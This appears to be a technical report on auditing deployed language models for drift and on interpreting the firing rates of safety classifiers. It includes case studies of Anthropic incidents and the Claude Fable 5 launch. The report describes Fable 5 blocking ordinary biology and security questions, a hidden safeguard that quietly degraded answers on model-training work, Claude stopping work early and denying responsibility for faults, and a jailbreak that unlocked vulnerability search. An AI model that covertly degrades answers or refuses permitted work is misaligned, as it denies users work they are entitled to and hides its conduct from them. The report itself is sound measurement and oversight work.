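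Many servers choose each token by adding random noise to the score of every possible token and taking the highest total. At a temperature T, the total for token i is:

total = scoreᵢ + T × noiseᵢ

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the server picks the second token. An auditor with the same model and seed gets the same totals, apart from rounding, and expects the same token. If the provider returned the first token instead, Token-DiFR records the gap of 0.3 between the two totals.

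A gap close to zero is probably due to rounding, but a large one suggests that the provider's scores were different. Token-DiFR caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over all tokens, and compares that average with results from setups known to be correct. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider followed the stated configuration.

The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through the reference model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again token by token. A deployer could therefore check answers that its customers have already received, as long as it knows the seeds and settings used to generate them.

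This requires the provider to accept a seed with each request and disclose how its server turns the seed into noise and uses the noise to choose a token. This code is already public for vLLM, a widely used open-source server. The auditor also needs the model's weights and details such as the temperature.

The table shows the AUC for one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was the hardest of the three tested because its scores varied more between types of hardware.

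| Departure from the stated configuration | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model quantized to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored calculations for earlier tokens reduced to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

For these figures, the researchers treated several hardware setups as equally correct, which made small departures harder to detect. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. Karvonen and colleagues also report that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit quantization of the model, which the rank test mostly missed, within a few thousand tokens.

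At temperature zero, the noise has no effect, so the provider doesn't have to share a seed. In November 2025, the researchers used this setting to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A check at temperature zero is evidence only about that setting, since a provider could serve other requests differently.

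A second method, Activation-DiFR, requires the provider to send a compressed copy of the model's activations with its answers. It detected 4-bit quantization from only two tokens. These copies could also help show whether a probe has changed. If they came from the layer that the probe reads and stayed the same for the same text, an unchanged probe should give nearly the same scores. A jump in its firing rate on that text would then suggest that the probe or its threshold had changed. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this use.

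### The 2025 audit and hardware attestation

In April 2025, before any of these three methods appeared, Cai and colleagues tested the tools then available for finding out whether a provider had secretly replaced a model. Most of them failed to detect quantization:

- Text classifiers trained to distinguish quantized models from the originals were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.
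- When the researchers asked models what they were, the answers gave the model's family and developer but rarely its exact size or precision.
- On a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits.
- Model Equality Testing had less than 20% power on the smaller model in the test. On the larger one, its power fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of answers came from the quantized version.

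They also compared answers from several APIs at temperature zero with answers from local copies of the same models. None of the 100 answers matched exactly. Token-DiFR measures how large each mismatch is instead of requiring identical text.

Cai and colleagues considered log-probabilities the strongest software method but still not accurate enough. They reported that the values varied with hardware and software, and thought the method couldn't work for proprietary models because the auditor needs a reference copy. Log-probability tracking instead uses the endpoint's earlier responses as the reference, so it can detect a change in a proprietary model, but it can't establish whether the model was the advertised one to begin with.

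They concluded that no software method then available both worked for every API and could withstand a provider determined to evade it. This still seems right, because each newer method needs either something the provider can withhold or a model whose weights are public.

They saw hardware attestation as the most robust alternative. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the provider can't secretly alter while the model is running. The hardware produces a signed record of the software and weights loaded there, and the customer checks it against the expected values. The customer then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer rather than the provider's word.

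Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without attestation | With attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by less than 3%, which is the figure that matters most to a busy provider. The overhead might differ for a large commercial model spread over many chips. Mathematical proofs that avoid trusting the hardware are far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

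The main obstacle to attestation is adoption. Providers would need suitable hardware, software that outsiders can inspect, and a way to publish and check hashes of their models.

Attestation could help answer questions about drift even if the weights stay secret. A provider could publish a hash of the weights, and a deployer who saw the same hash in March and June would know that the weights hadn't changed. If the signed record also covered the classifiers, probes and thresholds, it could show whether the model or the control had changed, which is very hard to establish from outputs. If the hash changed, the deployer would still have to test how the model's behaviour had changed.

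### Which method fits which kind of access

An auditor has no local copy of a closed model to use as a reference, but can sometimes use another endpoint instead. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, which are intermediaries that pass requests on to a model, by comparing them with reference endpoints. The 16 models it covers include versions of Claude and GPT. A mismatch suggests that the relay isn't serving the model it claims to serve. But if the developer changes the model everywhere at once, the relay and the reference endpoint will still match.

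Without log-probabilities or attestation, detecting an update to a closed model at its developer's own endpoint requires comparing new text with stored text.

| What the outsider has | Suitable method | Works for closed models? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers from two dates | Model Equality Testing, Stability Monitor or B3IT | Yes | Small or partial changes may need many answers |
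| Text from a second, trusted endpoint | Comparison of the two endpoints | Yes | Misses a change made at both |
| Log-probabilities from two dates | Log-probability tracking | Yes, if the endpoint returns them | Doesn't separate new weights from new serving software |
| Text answers and a reference model | Rank-based uniformity test | No | Mostly misses 8-bit quantization |
| Answers at temperature zero and a reference model | Token-DiFR without a shared seed | No | Tests only that setting |
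| Seeds, sampling details and a reference model | Token-DiFR | No, except for the model's owner | Needs the provider's cooperation |
| Compressed activations and a reference model | Activation-DiFR | No, except for the model's owner | The provider has to modify its server |
| Signed hardware records | Attestation | Yes, if the provider offers it | Shows that something changed but not how behaviour changed |

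## Changes the rate misses or shows only faintly

A provider may change its system for only some requests, for example by sending a tenth of them to new servers. Cai and colleagues describe the output of such an endpoint as a mixture of two models' answers, and note that the provider can have an innocent reason, such as spreading the load when one model is busy. The mixing makes the change in the overall firing rate smaller, an effect called dilution. If a share f of requests goes to the changed system, and the change raises the firing rate on those requests by d, the overall rate rises by only f × d.

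### What dilution costs

The number of requests needed to detect a change is roughly proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of requests affected, because it depends on the inverse square of the change in the overall rate. If the affected share falls from 16% to 0.8%, a factor of 20, a deployer needs about 400 times as much data. The table gives the number of independent requests needed in each period for a test at the 5% level with 80% power, assuming that the change doubles the firing rate on the requests it reaches.

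| Share of requests affected | New overall rate, if it was 1% | Requests needed | New overall rate, if it was 0.05% | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2,300 | 0.1% | 47,000 |
| 16% | 1.16% | 65,500 | 0.058% | 1.3 million |
| 0.8% | 1.008% | 24.4 million | 0.0504% | 492 million |
| 0.18% | 1.0018% | 480 million | 0.05009% | 9.7 billion |

At 10,000 requests a day and a starting rate of 1%, the deployer would need about a week of data from each period to detect a change that affected 16% of requests, and more than six years from each to detect one that affected 0.8%.

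Dilution also weakens direct tests of the model's text. *API-TAIL* scores each answer by how improbable its tokens are under a local copy of the model, then counts the answers that remain very unusual after a correction for temperature. In its hardest test with short answers, an older release, Qwen3.6-27B, secretly replaced Qwen3.8-27B on some of 200 requests. The method detected the substitution 73% of the time when the older model answered 25% of requests, 33% of the time at 10%, and 9% at 5%. With 400 requests, the detection rate for a 10% share rose to 62%.

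More data helps only if d is large enough. With longer answers and the older model served by its own developer, the method's power never exceeded 7%, even when the older model answered a quarter of 400 requests.

### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives unusually precise figures for a change that affected only a fraction of requests. On August 5, Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which it had set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

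Two other bugs had appeared by then. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured servers that run on Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

On August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic also deployed new code for choosing tokens. This exposed a fault in the compiler, which translates code for the chips, and the servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The fault depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

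Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

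Outsiders had even less information. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on its status page, stated on September 9 that the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic published the figures of 0.8% and 16% on September 17. Until then, a deployer had no value of f and so could not judge whether its own August data could have revealed the problem.

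The 16% applies to a single hour, and a monthly rate would have diluted it further. Even if the wrong servers had received 16% of requests throughout the last three days of August, the average for the month would have been about 2.2%. Those three days contain about a tenth of the month's requests, but detecting the change within them would take about a fiftieth as many requests as detecting it over the whole month. It would therefore be better to test the shorter window, provided the deployer had a reason to choose it before looking at the rates.

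### Splitting the counts to concentrate the signal

A deployer can partly undo dilution by counting separately within groups where f might be high. In 2025, individual users were such groups because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too, so some users received many bad answers while others received none.

Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and a control fires on 1% of normal requests and 10% of misrouted ones. If all the requests from eight users go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises from 1.00% to 1.07%. Compared with an equally long earlier period, that rise is only 1.6 standard errors, so the deployer would probably dismiss it.

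Now suppose the deployer counts the users who set off the control at least six times. By chance, about one user in every 2,000 would do so, so the deployer should expect none or one among its 1,000 users. It would find about eight, which would happen by chance less than once in a million. Real users differ in how often they normally set off the control, so the deployer should compare this count with the one from the earlier period. If the system had scattered the misrouted requests evenly over all 1,000 users, counting by user would have revealed almost nothing.

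About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the routing bug had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The share of requests misrouted was much smaller, because a user who sends many messages has many chances to have one misrouted. One bad answer among hundreds barely changes a user's average, so an affected user would not necessarily have had a noticeably different firing rate.

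Counting by product or platform would have helped too. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, and the corrupted output didn't reach either platform. A deployer that split its requests equally between Anthropic's API and Bedrock and pooled the counts would have roughly halved f. It would have needed four times as many requests, which would have taken twice as long to collect because pooling doubles the number available. Keeping the counts separate would also have let the deployer use Bedrock as a comparison group, because a change in what users were asking would probably have appeared on both platforms.

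The most informative split was by server, which outsiders usually can't see. At best, a deployer can log the region it sends each request to, if the provider offers a choice. Anthropic could have compared short requests on the wrong servers with short requests on the right ones. If the firing rate doubled from 1% to 2%, this comparison would have needed at most 2,300 misrouted requests, which would have arrived among the first 290,000 or so requests. Detecting the doubling from the overall rate would have required 24.4 million requests before the change and as many after it. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors of this kind.

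Dilution is much less of a problem when the affected requests produce something that almost never occurs otherwise, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English prompt. A handful of cases is then strong evidence, and the number of responses needed to find them grows as 1/f instead of 1/f². If f fell from 16% to 0.8%, detection would require 20 times as much data instead of 400 times. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the incident, and a deployer that stores its responses could easily run one too.

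### The Claude Code problems of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on April 23, describes a separate episode. It is easy to confuse with the earlier one because it also had three separate causes, but the faults were in the software around the model. They affected Claude Code, Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, while the API worked normally. Anthropic traced them to three changes:

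- **Reasoning effort.** On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium, which made the model think less before answering. It reversed this on April 7.
- **Lost reasoning.** On March 26, Anthropic began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
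- **Shorter answers.** On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It removed the line on April 20.

Users again complained before Anthropic's own tests found anything. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from staff, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. The prompt line about shorter answers had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

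The two episodes call for different outside tests. Regular text comparisons through the API might have detected the 2025 bugs, given enough requests, but would have found nothing in 2026. Sending stored prompts through Claude Code could have revealed the lower effort setting. It would still have missed the deletion bug if each prompt started a new session, because that bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

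Anthropic called such idle sessions a corner case, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) estimated that he spends more time prompting in them than in sessions he has just started. If they made up 50% of his requests and 5% of all users' requests, detecting the bug from his requests alone would take about a hundredth as many requests as detecting it from everyone's.

A daily benchmark had little chance of detecting the 3% drop. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. If about half of them succeed, chance alone gives the daily score a 95% range of 14 percentage points either way. Detecting a drop from 50% to 47% would take about 4,350 independent tasks, or 87 days of testing, in each period, but the line about shorter answers was in use for only four days. Reusing the same tasks every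 day would reduce the number needed, but probably not enough to detect the drop in that time.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis written by Claude, examines 6,852 Claude Code session logs. It includes counts from a home-made monitoring script that fires when Claude stops work early, denies responsibility for a fault or asks for unnecessary permission. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* attributes the same findings to Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, and reports that the count rose from zero to about ten a day.

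This series can't show how much the model changed. The author added each phrase the script looks for after a specific incident, so the control was changing along with whatever it measured. Traffic also grew, from 1,498 API requests in February to 119,341 in March. Running the finished script on the February transcripts and dividing the number of matches by the number of requests in each month would give a fairer comparison.

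The number of files Claude read per edit doesn't depend on the script. It fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The analysis attributes the drop to shorter reasoning by the model, but a change in the team's work could also have caused it.

### Why a flat rate is weak evidence of no change

A firing rate can stay level because two effects cancel. In the earlier example of a control for attack code, 2% of requests were about security, the model answered 30% of them with working attack code, and the control caught half of those answers. Suppose an update makes the model write attack code for 60% of security questions, in a style that the control catches only a quarter of the time. The rate is still 0.30%:

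| Per million requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Security questions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Answers with attack code | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Answers the control caught | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Answers that reached users | 3,000 | 9,000 |

Three times as much attack code reaches users, and the firing rate doesn't change. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but noise can hide the change in the rate if the effects nearly cancel. Cancellation would be routine if the control's owner adjusted its threshold to keep the firing rate near a target.

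A control also can't reveal changes in behaviour that it doesn't check for. A prompt-only classifier doesn't process the model's answers, and a classifier that checks answers for signs of weapons research isn't designed to flag forgetfulness or bad code. The rate at which either classifier fires could have stayed flat through both of Anthropic's episodes.

The rate could even have fallen as the answers got worse. If people had retried and sent 10% more harmless requests, none of which set off the control, a rate of 1.00% would have dropped to 0.91%. The deployer might have interpreted this as an improvement.

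Changes are also harder to detect when the firing rate is low, as the right-hand columns of the dilution table show. A control that fires on 0.05% of 1,000 requests a day fires about 15 times a month. If a change doubled the firing rate on 16% of requests, the deployer should expect 17 firings. The monthly count normally varies by about four in either direction, so the deployer would not notice the change and would learn almost nothing from a count that looked normal.

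### How to state a null result

"We found no change" is informative only when reported with the smallest change the data would have revealed. Anthropic found "no regressions" before it shipped the line about shorter answers, but that finding would have been more useful if Anthropic had also reported the smallest drop those evaluations could detect.

For two periods with n requests each, rearranging the sample-size formula gives approximately:

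smallest detectable change = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2p₀(1 − p₀)/n) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last factor adjusts for clustering, where m is the number of requests per user and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the baseline rate is 1%, the deployer has 300,000 requests in each period, and each user sends 20 requests with a correlation of 0.1. The formula gives 2.80 × 0.0257 × 1.70, or about 0.12 percentage points, so the deployer would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.12%.

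Dividing this by f gives the change in firing rate needed on the affected requests. If 16% of requests were affected, their firing rate would have to rise to about 1.8%. If 0.8% were affected, it would have to rise to about 16%, so even a tenfold increase would probably go unnoticed.

The deployer should also report a confidence interval for the difference between the periods, which shows the range of changes compatible with the data. If the rate went from 1.00% to 1.02%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.07 to +0.11 percentage points. A deployer that had decided in advance to ignore changes smaller than 0.15 points could report that any change in the overall rate was probably too small to matter.

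If the control never fired in n requests, the usual standard error is zero and can't provide a meaningful confidence interval. The 95% upper limit on the firing rate is about 3/n, so a control with no firings in 10,000 requests could still have a true rate of 0.03%, or 300 firings per million requests.

The calculation covers only chance and dilution, so the statement also has to specify what the control reads and which products it covers. A complete one might look like this:

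The provider's cyber classifier fired on 1.00% of 300,000 API requests in May and 1.02% of 300,000 in June, a difference of 0.02 percentage points (95% interval −0.07 to +0.11, allowing for clustering by user). We had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.12% across all requests. If a change affected only 16% of requests, the rate on those requests would have had to rise to 1.8% for us to have the same chance of detecting it. This classifier reads only prompts, so the result is not evidence about the model's answers. We did not count firings in the chat app or the coding tool.

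## A worked case: Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers in 2026

The faults in Claude during 2025 and early 2026 would barely have affected firing rates. But in the three months after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced several changes that must have affected the model's firing rates, most of them to the controls. Users could see when most of these controls fired, several outside groups measured how often they did, and Anthropic later explained much of what it had changed.

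Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, separate classifiers screen for cybersecurity requests, biology and chemistry requests, and attempts at distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, it goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead, except on the API, where this fallback is optional.

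| Date in 2026 | Change | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | New model and new controls |
| June 10 | Anthropic says it will make a hidden safeguard visible | What happens when a control fires |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends access | No traffic |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | Control |
| July 24 | Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5 | Fallback model |
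| August 7 | Anthropic releases a retrained biology classifier | Control |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 replaces Fable 5 as the newest version | Model, control and price |

### The launch rates and their denominators

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company that tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before the release, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports 2% for one of the ten, GDPval-AA, which consists of realistic office work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks.

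| Rate | Denominator | Inputs | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions | Early use by Anthropic's customers | Anthropic |
| About 8% | Tasks | Ten benchmarks combined | Artificial Analysis |
| 2% | Tasks | GDPval-AA, office work | Artificial Analysis |
| 9% | Questions | Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | Artificial Analysis |
| 9% | Questions | AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge | Artificial Analysis |
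| About 35% | Tasks | Agents' Last Exam, long agent tasks | The benchmark's evaluators |

These figures are consistent. The 8% is an average across benchmarks, including those that produced the 2% and both 9% figures, and most of the fallbacks behind it were on science questions. Science questions are presumably less common among requests from Anthropic's customers than on an exam, so one would expect the same classifiers to produce a lower rate among customers.

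Longer tasks are also more likely to include a fallback. If each request independently had a 0.51% chance of fallback, 5% of ten-request sessions would include at least one, as would 35% of 84-request tasks. Task length alone could therefore explain the difference between Anthropic's figure and the one for Agents' Last Exam, although the exam's science questions probably contributed.

The 35% may also count something other than fallbacks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and the composite was 22.0%. If the composite is a simple average over all tasks, only about 15% of tasks were diverted. The article doesn't explain why this differs from the 35%.

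### The same questions on two models

A deployer who moved a biology tutoring product from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on launch day would have seen the safety classifiers fire much more often. The counts alone couldn't have ruled out a change in students' questions as the cause, but sending the same questions to both models could have.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test that mentions no sponsor, did this with 120 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each one to both models through Claude Code, using a new process each time.

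| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Because the questions and the software were the same for both models, the difference must come from the system behind the name "Fable 5". The blocked questions returned policy errors instead of answers, which suggests that a control blocked them rather than the model declining to answer.

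The test is too small to support all of its report's conclusions. The report stresses that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The result for computer security is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

That result also shows that a fixed prompt set can miss refusals of ordinary requests. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger a refusal. Exam questions test basic knowledge, such as what a firewall does, which few security professionals ask a model about. The cybersecurity classifier had a clean record on the prompt set because the set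 didn't include these professionals' everyday requests.

People who count fallbacks are a third group that could have been misled, because a log of fallbacks would have shown none of the blocks in this test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Claude Code as switching to Opus 4.8 automatically, but all 43 blocks came back as errors, perhaps because the tester ran Claude Code from a script.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports a much smaller observation. The day after launch, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. When the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, the question may have been close to the threshold, or something else in the first conversation may have set off the classifier. Asking ten times on each date,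 in new conversations, would have helped to separate these possibilities.

### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Only Anthropic could establish that the biology blocks were deliberate. In August it confirmed that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A narrower classifier needed more research, and waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

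Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the general approach, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In the epidemiologists' formula, this means lower specificity in exchange for higher sensitivity. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

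This reasoning is sound, but the false alarms affect people with ordinary questions about biology or computer security, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would find this frustrating. For an outside observer, a high firing rate at launch was also weak evidence of widespread misuse, because Anthropic had chosen to accept many false alarms.

### Scores with and without fallback

When a fallback model answers some of the questions, a benchmark score reflects the performance of both models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on public and private benchmarks, scored Fable 5 in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

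A reader without access to the logs can also estimate from the two scores how often the control fired. If they come from the same set of answers, the difference of 37.62 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. That puts the refusal rate on this test at around 40%.

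On the Vals Index, a broader measure, the score was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. Using fallback hardly changes the score on tests where the classifiers rarely fire. On a science test, it can change the score by more than almost any difference between current models. A tester who turned on fallback between two monthly runs would record a gain of nearly 38 points from the same model.

Anthropic's data retention terms prevented some tests. The company keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which it says helps it detect new attacks and reduce false positives. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to submit its private questions under these terms. Anyone who uses a secret set of prompts to check for drift has the same problem, because the provider will hold a copy after the first run.

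### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's testing and safeguards, included one control that Anthropic intended to be invisible to users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the passage. When a request was aimed at developing frontier language models, for example by building infrastructure to train them, the safeguard would weaken Fable 5's answer instead of triggering a fallback, and the user would get no notice. The card lists three methods for doing this: changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its output, and using a small amount of extra fine-tuning.

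A deployer can't detect a control like this by counting firings, because a firing leaves nothing in the response to count. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the control would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a deployer sending 10,000 requests a day would have received three weakened answers a day on average, though a company that trains its own models might have received far more. Ready gives the same figure as a share of developers, but the two shares can differ. If each affected developer sent only a few such requests among thousands, 0.03% of traffic could involve a much larger share of developers.

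The safeguard would also have been hard to detect with a fixed prompt set. It was in place from the first day, so nobody had earlier answers from Fable 5 to compare with, and few people had access to Mythos 5. The best available test was probably to send questions about training infrastructure to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and see whether Fable 5, the stronger model, did unexpectedly badly. Even then, as Ready points out, a poor answer might mean that the model was confused, the user had given it bad context, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

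After a day of protests, Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy. It told Fortune (2026) that, from that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and API customers would get a reason. Someone with only the counts would have seen a new category of firing and might have concluded that Anthropic had just added a restriction. Rerunning stored prompts about model training would have reinforced that mistake, since Fable 5 would have answered them on Tuesday, but by the end of the week they would have fallen back to Opus 4.8. Only the system card and Anthropic's statement showed that the restriction had been there all along.

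Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust and takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrower, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

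Critics objected both to the concealment and to the restriction itself, and making the safeguard visible answered only the first objection. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that he could lose access to a leading model's abilities without being told. Ready argued that ordinary companies now train recommendation and search models, and that they can't rely on a tool that may quietly stop helping. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction because Anthropic would keep its best model for its own frontier research while denying it to everyone else. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely.

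The critics seem to have the better case on concealment. Anthropic is right that a visible signal helps attackers probe a safeguard, but the same signal lets customers and auditors measure it. Once a provider says it secretly weakens some answers on a subject, users have reason to suspect every disappointing answer on that subject, including those the safeguard never affected.

### The suspension and the return

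On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* attributes the order to a jailbreak Amazon discovered that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that weaker models could find the same flaws.

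Anyone collecting a baseline therefore had less than four days to do it. At 10,000 requests a day, that is fewer than 40,000 requests, not quite enough to distinguish a firing rate of 1.0% from a later rate of 1.2%. They could not collect more data afterwards, because the June system never returned. During the suspension, the firing rate was undefined, so a dashboard that showed it as zero would have been wrong.

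Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Without that announcement, a rise in cybersecurity fallbacks in July would have had several plausible explanations. For example, the users may well have changed. At launch, paid subscription plans included Fable 5 at no extra cost. After its return, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, and then had to buy credits. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft resumed on a separate schedule. People who stayed under the new terms may have been heavier users with more technical work.

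Benchmarks hold the tasks constant, so they avoid this problem. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares results from June and July on two benchmarks that Mercor, an AI company, publishes itself and has an interest in promoting. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, Fable 5 scored 54.8% after its return, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss was in one half of the test:

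| Mercor's test | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

In the Observability tasks, the model debugs software using the kind of monitoring data a live system produces. Mercor doesn't state how many attempts it made, but all four APEX-SWE scores in the table are exact multiples of 1/300. If each half had 300 independent attempts, the drop in Observability is almost five standard errors. If each half instead had three attempts at each of 100 tasks, and all three attempts at a task always had the same outcome, the drop is still nearly three standard errors. The drop in Integration is half a standard error and could easily be chance.

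Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier. The results fit that explanation, since Anthropic had predicted more false positives in debugging, and the flat result on APEX-Agents makes a general decline in the model less likely. But Mercor gives no count of fallbacks, and the size of the drop is a little surprising. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall. If it did equally well on Observability, and if the diverted tasks were typical, the classifier would have had to divert about 79% of Observability tasks to lower the score by 19.3 points. If Mercor counted blocked tasks as failures, blocking 28% would have been enough.

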